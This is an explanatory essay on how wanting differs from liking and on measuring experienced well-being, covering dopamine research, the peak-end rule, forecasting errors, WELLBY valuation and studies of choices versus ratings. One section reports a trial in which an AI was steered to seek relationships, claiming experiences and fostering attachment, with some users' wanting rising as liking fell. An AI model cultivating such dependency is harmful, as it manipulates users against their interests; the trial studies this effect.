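In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues thought so too, until experiments on food reward in rats changed their minds. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue instead that dopamine in the mesolimbic system, which runs from the midbrain to areas such as the nucleus accumbens, makes rewards, and especially the cues that signal them, attractive. In their view, the pleasure of having a reward does not depend on this dopamine.

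They often write "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the everyday sense of the word. Someone who wants to pass an exam, in the everyday sense, has a goal in mind and can say what it is. "Wanting" is closer to the pull of a bakery window on someone who has just had lunch, and it can work without her noticing. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for plain saline. The users said both were placebo and often insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The button presses revealed a preference that asking the users would have missed, but could not show that the drug gave them no pleasure.

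### Reading liking from a face

Sweet tastes make human babies lick their lips, and bitter tastes make them gape. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Experimenters can therefore measure liking in a rat by putting a solution directly into its mouth and watching its face. The rat doesn't have to approach the solution or work for it, so its reaction doesn't depend on how hard it would try to get more.

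These expressions are more than a fixed reflex to sugar, because rats trained to be averse to a sweet taste start to gape at it. Researchers still have to infer whether a rat consciously feels pleasure, partly from how much its reactions resemble a baby's.

### Separating the two in animals

Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine still seem to like sugar, which is evidence against the idea that dopamine causes pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy the dopamine supply to the relevant parts of the brain. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of it never ate or drank voluntarily, but they reacted to a sweet solution in their mouths as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and a drug that improves taste without acting on dopamine increased their liking reactions, so their facial expressions could still show a change in pleasure.

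*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes experiments on mice with raised dopamine instead. A mutation left the mice with only 10 per cent of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, and so with 70 per cent more dopamine between their brain cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and were harder to distract. But they showed no more liking reactions to the taste of sugar than ordinary mice did.

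The mutant mice also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so perhaps they ran better because they learned better. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a review, describes an experiment in which mice that produced no dopamine could still learn where to find food in a maze if caffeine made them active enough to explore. They showed what they had learned on a later day, when a drug restored their dopamine. The experimenters concluded that mice need dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or to learn about it.

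Other brain sites can increase liking. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. Opioids (a family of chemicals that includes morphine and some that the brain makes itself) acting in these hotspots increase the pleasure of tastes.

Experimenters have made rats pursue something painful. A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after one or two shocks. When researchers stimulated part of the amygdala each time a rat met the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and would climb over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge report that the shocks remained unpleasant and the stimulation did not increase liking.

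In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever signalled a taste as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid it. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the taste disgusting and so had no memory of enjoying it.

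This experiment shows that wanting can change at once, without any new experience of the reward. An analyst who knew only how the rats had reacted to salt before would have expected them to avoid the lever. The experiment doesn't show wanting without liking, because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, a lack of sodium makes animals like salt more as well as want it more.

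Together these experiments are strong evidence that wanting and liking can separate, because interventions in both directions separated them. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary life. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting normally works by influencing how much value a reward has, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. *Dissociation of wanting and liking in the sucrose preference test* tries to address a weakness of comparing two kinds of behaviour. Earlier researchers had measured wanting and liking in separate tests, so some of the difference could come from the tests themselves.

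### The evidence from addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge first applied the distinction between wanting and liking to addiction in 1993. Under their theory, incentive sensitisation, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drug cues, and this can last for years after they stop. Wanting then grows out of proportion to liking. In their 2024 review, they cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

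One critic objected that drug users often don't lose their pleasure in the drug. Robinson and Berridge answer that their theory never required a loss of pleasure, although they admit that a diagram in their 1993 paper gave that impression. Their answer is consistent with the theory, and it helps anyone looking for the same pattern elsewhere, because wanting has already diverged from liking if someone pursues a thing more and more but enjoys it exactly as much as before.

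Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, provides some of the best evidence in people. Patients who seem apathetic towards rewards still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, some of them for gambling, shopping or sex.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that thirty years of evidence have strengthened their theory, but they are reviewing their own work, and supporters of rival theories put more weight on withdrawal, habit or impaired self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these contribute, and that many people who use drugs never become sensitised. They developed the theory to explain drug addiction, then extended it to some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters because brain scans show similar overreactions to cues. This evidence falls far short of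 showing that someone who watches too many videos is in the same state.

### Dopamine and music

An experiment on music contradicts the claim that dopamine has no part in pleasure. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019), 27 healthy people listened to music in three sessions. They took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, before one session; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, before another; and a placebo before the other. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone reduced both. According to a summary from ICREA, a Catalan research institution, these results challenge the animal evidence, and dopamine may play a different or additional role in humans, particularly in abstract activities such as listening to music.

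Robinson and Berridge's review does not discuss the music experiment. Someone defending their view could reply that people who say they are enjoying a song may partly be reporting how much they want to hear what comes next. They could also reply that the drugs might affect pleasure indirectly, through the opioid system, since *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* cites recent evidence that opioid receptors contribute to the response to pleasurable music. The first reply is not fully convincing, because when researchers blocked dopamine in studies of food, cocaine and heroin, people reported less wanting but no less liking. People can evidently tell the two apart at least some of the time.

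The music result comes from a small group, but it is a good reason to doubt that dopamine never affects human pleasure. It is weaker evidence against the idea that wanting and liking can separate, because the two changed together in this experiment, as they usually do.

### A test that needs no brain scan

An analyst can look for a gap between wanting and liking without settling what dopamine does.

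1. Measure pursuit by something people do, such as how often they come back when they are free to stay away, or how much time or money they give up. Researchers who study food also measure how quickly people pick one item over another, as *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes.
2. Measure pleasure during each use or straight afterwards, since people can be wrong about how much they will enjoy something.
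3. Repeat both measures for several weeks, because novelty can make almost anything enjoyable at first.
4. Give a randomly chosen comparison group a different version of the product, and compare the trends.

Suppose the viewer opens the video app 5 times an evening in the first week and 8 times in the fourth, while her average rating falls from 6 to 4. If her rating had risen to 7 instead, the extra visits could mean that she had found better videos. The falling rating is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove harm. Someone who enjoys the gym less may still go more often because it is making her stronger. The analyst should also check whether people gain anything besides pleasure.

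### Four weeks with a friendly AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a test of this kind with 2,028 British adults. To vary how strongly an AI model tried to form a relationship with its user, they trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they could add to the model's internal calculations in larger or smaller amounts. At the highest setting the model was warm, joked, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences, while at the lowest it was cold and formal.

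Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how likeable and how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

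In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth their advantage was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the friendly versions, whose scores fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold versions, whose scores rose by 0.19. Developers often train AI systems on ratings from single sessions, which here would have greatly overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness.

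Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week on average. It rose more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions, where it was about 6 points higher over the whole month. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing pull towards the model.

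Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens, so growing attachment is not in itself a bad sign. They are more worried about this case because participants also felt less connected to the model and less understood by it as the weeks passed. These feelings declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

### What happened to individuals

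The researchers also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, and sorted people by the direction of the two trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0 per cent of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. It would be a mistake to read this figure as the share of users who were becoming dependent, because it covers everyone in the trial, including those who talked to the cold versions, and the main classification counts any trend, however slight. Some people would also fall into this group by coincidence. Wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41.1 per cent, so about 28 per cent would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share was lower because wanting and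 liking tended to rise or fall together.

The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. This was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025) but would be borderline in a two-sided one. The effect was clearer when people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The first group had one extra case for every 11 people, a difference of about 9 points.

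### Did they get anything else out of it?

Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The estimates were precise enough that an average benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. These versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

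This result compares a friendly AI with a cold one, so it doesn't show whether talking to either is better than not talking to an AI. To examine that, the researchers compared these participants with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single session with the model and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. Participants who had discussed emotional matters every weekday were no better off than the single-session group, while those who had discussed policy had better emotional health. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

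The same problem affects the trial's main behavioural measure of attachment. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, and 44 per cent chose it. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, but again the comparison was not randomised. The month-long trial did randomise participants between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI, and the relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average.

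The evidence about wanting therefore rests mainly on what participants said. They said they were sad, and those who had talked to relationship-seeking versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher. Both answers are relevant, but people can be sad to lose something simply because they enjoy it. The cocaine experiment suggests that such answers would miss some wanting entirely. The trial did not test any brain mechanism, so it can't show whether the dopamine system was responsible.

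Participants also followed a fixed timetable and received pay for their time, so they could not start extra conversations if they came to want more of them. A stronger trial would leave the AI available for some weeks after the payments stopped and record who came back, how often, and how much they enjoyed it.

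## Measuring how experiences feel and how well people predict it

The viewer from the first section gives the last half hour of her evening 3 out of 10. She could score it beforehand as a guess, while watching, or the next morning, and the three scores might differ. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes four kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in her choices, which an observer infers from her 90 minutes of viewing. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while she lives through it. Remembered utility is how she later judges it felt, and predicted utility is how she expects it to feel.

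In one of their examples, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good, although one hurts him. People with normal memories avoid this mistake, but they also have to choose by what they remember and predict, since nobody can feel an experience before having it.

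### Adding up moments

To compare whole episodes, an analyst has to combine many momentary ratings into one total. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use the example of a course of painful daily injections to explain the case for adding the ratings. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, the suffering in the whole course is the sum of the pain from each injection.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and his co-authors set out three conditions for adding up moments:

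1. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole episode, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that, given a consistent and continuous ranking of episodes, these conditions hold if and only if the ranking follows

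total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the rating at time t. The function v converts ratings into values, never falls as the rating rises, and gives a neutral moment a value of zero. In other words, the analyst converts each moment's rating into a value and adds up the values over time.

Converting pain ratings into how bad the patient considers each minute can change which treatment comes out worse. Suppose one treatment causes pain of 4 for 20 minutes and another causes pain of 8 for 8 minutes. Adding the raw ratings for each minute gives 80 for the first and 64 for the second, so the first looks worse. But if the patient considers a minute at 8 three times as bad as a minute at 4, the totals are equivalent to 20 and 24 minutes at 4, and the second is worse. Adding raw ratings also requires assuming that a step from 3 to 4 matters as much as a step from 7 to 8.

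The third condition is the most demanding. A walk may be delightful after a morning at a desk and miserable after a morning of tennis, so it has no fixed value to add. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the analyst adds feelings, not activities, and the walker's ratings already reflect her tired legs. This answer works only if the ratings capture everything that matters. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are independent of one another and that researchers can measure so completely. Mitrouchev, in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with the same independence condition and with ignoring when a feeling occurs. Kahneman and colleagues recommend their total only where someone has already judged that feelings are a relevant standard.

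### Collecting the ratings

In experience sampling, people rate their feelings whenever a message prompts them. The timing is random, so if someone spends a tenth of her day commuting, about a tenth of the prompts should reach her then. A simple average of her ratings therefore approximates her average feeling over time.

*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) analysed four such studies, with 1,889 participants in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, researchers sent participants four or five prompts a day asking how happy they felt at that moment or had felt during a recent activity. This takes a lot of effort from both participants and researchers. In the largest study, participants answered an average of 66 of about 112 prompts. If people ignore prompts when they are busy or upset, the measure of their average happiness will be wrong.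 The prompts also stopped at 6 or 6.30 in the evening, so they would probably have missed the viewer's videos.

*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) introduced a cheaper alternative, the Day Reconstruction Method. Respondents first write a diary that divides the previous day into episodes, then report what they felt in each episode and how strongly (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006, *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*). In the version that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes, they rate four positive and eight negative feelings from 0 to 6.

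The analyst then weights each episode by its length. Suppose the viewer rates her happiness at 3 for an hour of cooking, 2 for 90 minutes of videos and 5 for half an hour on the phone to her sister. The plain average is 3.3, but the average weighted by time is 2.8, because the videos lasted longest and had the lowest rating.

Diary reports by 909 employed women about the previous day closely matched established findings from experience sampling. This supports using such diaries to describe groups. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate for any one woman, who may write down how she usually feels about commuting instead of how she felt that day. When a diary is too much work, *Back to Bentham?* suggests asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

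### The peak-end rule

Giving an episode a single score afterwards is easier than rating it moment by moment, but people don't seem to reach that score by adding up the moments. According to the peak-end rule, the score is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one.

| | Pain ratings | Sum | Average of peak and end | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter procedure | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
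| Longer procedure | 2, 5, 8, 5, 2 | 22 | 5 | 4.4 |

The longer procedure includes all the pain of the shorter one plus more, but the rule predicts that she will remember it as milder. A plain average also makes it look milder, though by less. Both averages leave out how long the pain lasted, an omission psychologists call duration neglect.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds but lasted another 30, during which the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half of the students had the short trial first. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

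The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment, participants didn't rate their discomfort as they went along, and 24 of 37 chose the long trial. The samples were small, but two thirds of the participants across both experiments chose the long trial, which nobody trying to minimise pain would do.

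### A longer colonoscopy

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain every minute and did not know which group they were in.

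Patients who had the extended procedure reported less pain in the final minutes than those who had the usual one, 1.7 out of 10 compared with 2.5. Afterwards they also rated the whole procedure as less uncomfortable, 4.4 compared with 4.9. But the extended procedure was less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for the extended procedure and 99 for the usual one. The trial is therefore good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but it doesn't show that a group with more total measured pain remembered the procedure as less painful.

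It also only partly supports the peak-end rule. The patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), and hardly at all with length (0.10).

The researchers hoped that milder memories would bring more patients back for another examination. Over about five years, 53 per cent of the extended group returned, against 48 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, the difference became statistically significant, with 41 per cent higher odds of returning in the extended group. The adjustment was reasonable because the extended group happened to include more people who had never had a colonoscopy before and more with normal results, and both kinds of patient return less often.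 But the researchers used a statistical search to choose these three factors, so the result is suggestive at best. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, reports a significant increase without mentioning the adjustment.

### How well the rule has held up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations. The average across the whole experience predicted those evaluations about as well, and duration had almost no effect. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people give special weight to the peak and the end. Someone who has a good month will usually have a good best day and a good last day too, so peaks and ends can predict how she remembers the month even if her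 memory reflects the average of all its days.

Scharbert and colleagues dealt with this by testing whether peaks and ends predicted people's answers beyond what their average happiness predicted. They defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks, and asked about happiness in three ways. Of the resulting 18 tests, 10 were significant. When people rated the statement "In general, I feel happy", both their best moment and their last moment influenced the answer. When the researchers instead asked them to estimate the average of their own earlier answers, neither moment influenced the estimate, although their best day and best week still did. Asking for an average therefore seems to be an easy way to reduce the bias, but it doesn't remove every error. People still remembered being both happier and more anxious than they had reported during the month.

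The rule also fails in some settings. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. Under the rule, a good gift followed by a lesser one should have pleased them less than the good gift alone, but it did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research with the Day Reconstruction Method in three national samples. In that research, the average of people's feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated a whole day, and endings hardly mattered. Duration neglect in a short, painful laboratory trial is therefore a poor reason to assume that people ignore duration when they judge an ordinary day.

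### Is it a mistake to choose by memory?

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. No participant mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. *Back to Bentham?* cites further evidence from hypothetical episodes. People mostly followed the peak-end rule when they judged the episodes one at a time, but they almost always took the one with less pain when they chose between a long and a short one side by side.

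But a preference for a good ending isn't always an error. Suppose two holidays contain the same seven days in opposite orders, so one gets better and the other gets worse. The order may change how the days feel, since a dull day may be more disappointing after a splendid one, and the ratings would reflect that. But even if a traveller would rate each day the same in either order, she might still prefer the improving holiday because she cares about how the week unfolds as a whole. The sum of her ratings can't represent that preference.

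Memories also affect how people feel later. A traveller may enjoy remembering a safari for years, and Kahneman and colleagues would add those moments of pleasure to the total. A patient with a milder memory of a colonoscopy may dread the next one less, and the next one might find a cancer early, so she could reasonably accept an extra minute of discomfort for the milder memory. Armitage argues, however, that a doctor who prolongs the procedure without telling her fails to respect her autonomy, although telling her might weaken the effect.

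An analyst can often tell an error from a preference by describing both episodes to the person side by side, including how long each lasted, and asking which one she would repeat. If she switches to the shorter one, her memory probably misled her. If she still wants the longer one because of how it ends, the sum of her ratings is not a good enough reason to overrule her.

### Predicting how things will feel

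People make many choices about things they have never experienced, so they have no memory to go by. It can also be hard for them to predict how much they will like familiar things. In two experiments that *Back to Bentham?* cites, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or listening to it repeatedly.

Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues argued in 1998 that people overestimate how long events will affect their happiness. Assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if their university denied them tenure. Former assistant professors who had been denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it. Gilbert and his co-authors think people overlook how good they will be at explaining away bad news. But the two groups of former assistant professors may have differed in ways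 other than tenure.

Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent error in these predictions came from mismatched questions. Suppose a voter predicts that she will feel 2 out of 10 if her candidate loses, but a week after the defeat she says she feels 6. The gap may arise because she predicted how she would feel when thinking about the defeat, while the later question asked how she felt in general. In studies of an election and an exam, they found that people accurately predicted their feelings about the event itself but overestimated its effect on their feelings in general, and that clarifying the question reduced the error.

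Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that their critics' meta-analysis had left out or misclassified relevant studies, and that people also overestimate their reactions when the two questions match. A 2019 paper by Lench, Levine and colleagues partly reconciled the two positions. It found that students awaiting exam marks and Americans awaiting the result of the 2016 election predicted the intensity of their emotions better than they predicted how often they would feel them or their general mood.

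The critique shows that people know more about their own emotions than the early studies suggested, but many of their decisions are still open to error. Someone who takes a job because she expects it to improve her mood for years will spend most of that time thinking about other things. Even if she correctly predicts how pleased she will be whenever she thinks about the job, she can overestimate how much it will improve her overall mood.

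### Projection bias

People also tend to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this projection bias. In a simple version of their 2003 model,

predicted taste = (1 − α) × later taste + α × present taste

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who expects no change. Suppose that at breakfast the viewer has no desire for videos, and that in the evening she will want 90 minutes of them. If α is 0.4, she will predict at breakfast that she is going to want 54 minutes. She knows that her desire will grow, but underestimates by how much.

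In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. The options included healthy snacks, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as chocolate bars. The researchers varied whether the workers were likely to be hungry when they chose and when the snack arrived.

| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
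|---|---|---|
| Delivery at a hungry time of day | 78% | 56% |
| Delivery soon after lunch | 42% | 26% |

The workers took future hunger into account, since both groups chose more unhealthy snacks for the hungry time of day. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it would be gone long before the snack arrived. We can estimate α roughly by treating 78 and 26 per cent as the workers' true tastes when hungry and not hungry. Workers who were not hungry but were choosing for a hungry time should then have chosen unhealthy snacks 78 per cent of the time. They did so 56 per cent of the time, which is about 40 per cent of the way from 78 to 26, so α is about 0.4. This assumes that misprediction explains the whole gap. Hunger might also have made it harder to choose the apple for next week, even for workers who knew exactly how they would feel.

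Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang looked for the same bias in American catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. If the day's weather influences buyers too much, those who order on very cold days should be more likely to regret it and return the item. In 2007 they reported that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, buyers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return the item, in relative terms. A return rate of 15 per cent, for example, would rise to about 15.6 per cent. The effect is small, but it comes from ordinary purchases by people spending their own money.

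A prediction therefore partly reflects the person's state when she made it. An analyst who wants to know how the viewer expects to feel this evening should ask her both at breakfast and late at night, and compare each answer with what she reports while watching.

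## Using happiness and life-satisfaction ratings

Asking people how they feel several times a day for weeks is too expensive for most purposes, so national surveys usually ask each person to rate their life overall with a single number. Economists use these ratings to estimate how much unemployment, noise or a bereavement harms people, and the British Treasury has set a price for one point on the scale. That price makes sense only if ratings measure something close to what people value and one person's 7 means roughly the same as another's.

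### Three kinds of question

In the World Values Survey, people say how satisfied they are with their "life as a whole these days". Gallup's interviewers use a ladder devised by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. They ask people to imagine steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say which step they are on. In other surveys, people report recent feelings, such as whether they felt happy much of the time during the past week.

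The answers can differ for good reasons. A woman with a month-old baby may have felt wretched all week and still give her life 9 out of 10. On the ladder, two people in similar circumstances may choose different steps because one of them can imagine a much better life for herself.

### From a rating to a sum of money

The simplest way to turn ratings into a welfare figure is to add them up over people and years, as described in the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020). The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the recommended value of one WELLBY as £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

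The values in pounds come from sources other than the ratings. A background paper to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* explains that the lower figure is meant to be consistent with the value officials already place on a year of healthy life, while the upper figure comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

A briefing from the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the existing 2021 guidance and a February revision of the Green Book, the government's manual for judging spending.

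Suppose a council pays for volunteers to visit 200 isolated older people. For two years, their life satisfaction is 0.4 points higher than that of a randomly chosen comparison group. Ignoring any discount for the second year, the benefit is

200 × 0.4 × 2 = 160 WELLBYs,

which is worth about £2.55 million at £15,920 each. If the visits cost £2.3 million, they pass the test. But if we raise the bottom of the Treasury's range in the same proportion as the central value, the benefit is only about £1.96 million, and they fail.

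The council would also get 160 WELLBYs by raising the ratings of 20 desperate people by 4 points each. The method treats the two results as equally good because it gives every step on the scale equal weight.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

Economists who use ratings in place of choices often assume that people choose whatever they think will give them the highest well-being. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this on 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One of the 13 imaginary decisions was between a job that paid 80,000 dollars and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that paid 140,000 dollars and allowed six. Most participants said both which job they would choose and which they thought would make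 them happier or more satisfied.

Across all the decisions, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly in the same direction. In the Denver sample, 12 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. A choice between an apple and an orange served as a check, since little besides enjoyment was at stake. The answers to that question conflicted only 5 per cent of the time, and neither kind of conflict was clearly more common.

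Conflicts were more common in decisions modelled on ones students had described as important in their own lives. When the choice was between following an interest and pursuing a practical career, 35 per cent expected the interest to make them happier but chose the career. Students were also more likely to choose an option if they thought it would give them a sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status, even after the researchers allowed for how happy they expected it to make them. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. It explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding 11 other considerations raised this only to 41 per cent.

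The choices were hypothetical, and asking each person both questions may have prompted some to give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap shrank by about a third.

In all seven decisions involving money, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their well-being. Prices based on well-being ratings may therefore be higher than what people would pay. Suppose a survey links living near a park to 0.2 extra points of life satisfaction, and an extra £1,000 a year to 0.02 points. The analyst would value the park at £10,000 a year. If money counts twice as much in people's choices as in their ratings, people would pay only £5,000 a year.

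### Trade-offs in a real career decision

The same four economists then studied a decision with real consequences. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a computer matches them to places using a procedure that gives them almost no reason to misreport their preferences. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) describes a survey of 561 students who had recently submitted their rankings. For each of their top four programmes, the students predicted their happiness, life satisfaction and position on the ladder, and rated nine features of the programme.

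The researchers estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' choices and in each kind of rating. In the table, a weight of 1 is the average for the nine features.

| Feature | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
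| Appeal to the student's partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In their choices, students gave prestige more than one and a half times as much weight as social life. Their ladder ratings imply that prestige has about a quarter of the weight of social life, and their happiness ratings imply that it has none. Across all nine features, the median error from using ratings instead of choices was 63 per cent for the ladder, 73 per cent for life satisfaction and 99 per cent for happiness.

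The researchers also asked how happy the students expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement, to check whether they were accepting a few unhappy years for the sake of happiness later. They combined these answers with happiness during training, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices, but the typical error was still 87 per cent.

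Ratings did much better at predicting which of two programmes a student preferred. When a student put two programmes on different steps of the ladder, she preferred the higher one 80 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the large errors about trade-offs, because a programme that is better in most respects ranks higher whatever weight each feature has. Policies often have no such clear advantage. A cigarette tax, for example, makes smokers poorer and perhaps healthier, so whether it leaves them better off depends on the weights, and ratings and choices differ most on those weights.

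The students answered just after making their choices and may have adjusted their predictions to match, so the true gap could be larger.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Both of these studies used predicted well-being. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) measured well-being after people had lived with the result. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Real payments depended on the answers. The median amount was $100 and the mean was $180, so by the usual economic interpretation, Facebook was worth a great deal to its users.

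About 61 per cent asked for less than 102 dollars to leave. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these people to do so and compared them with the rest. Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent less time online, and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised.

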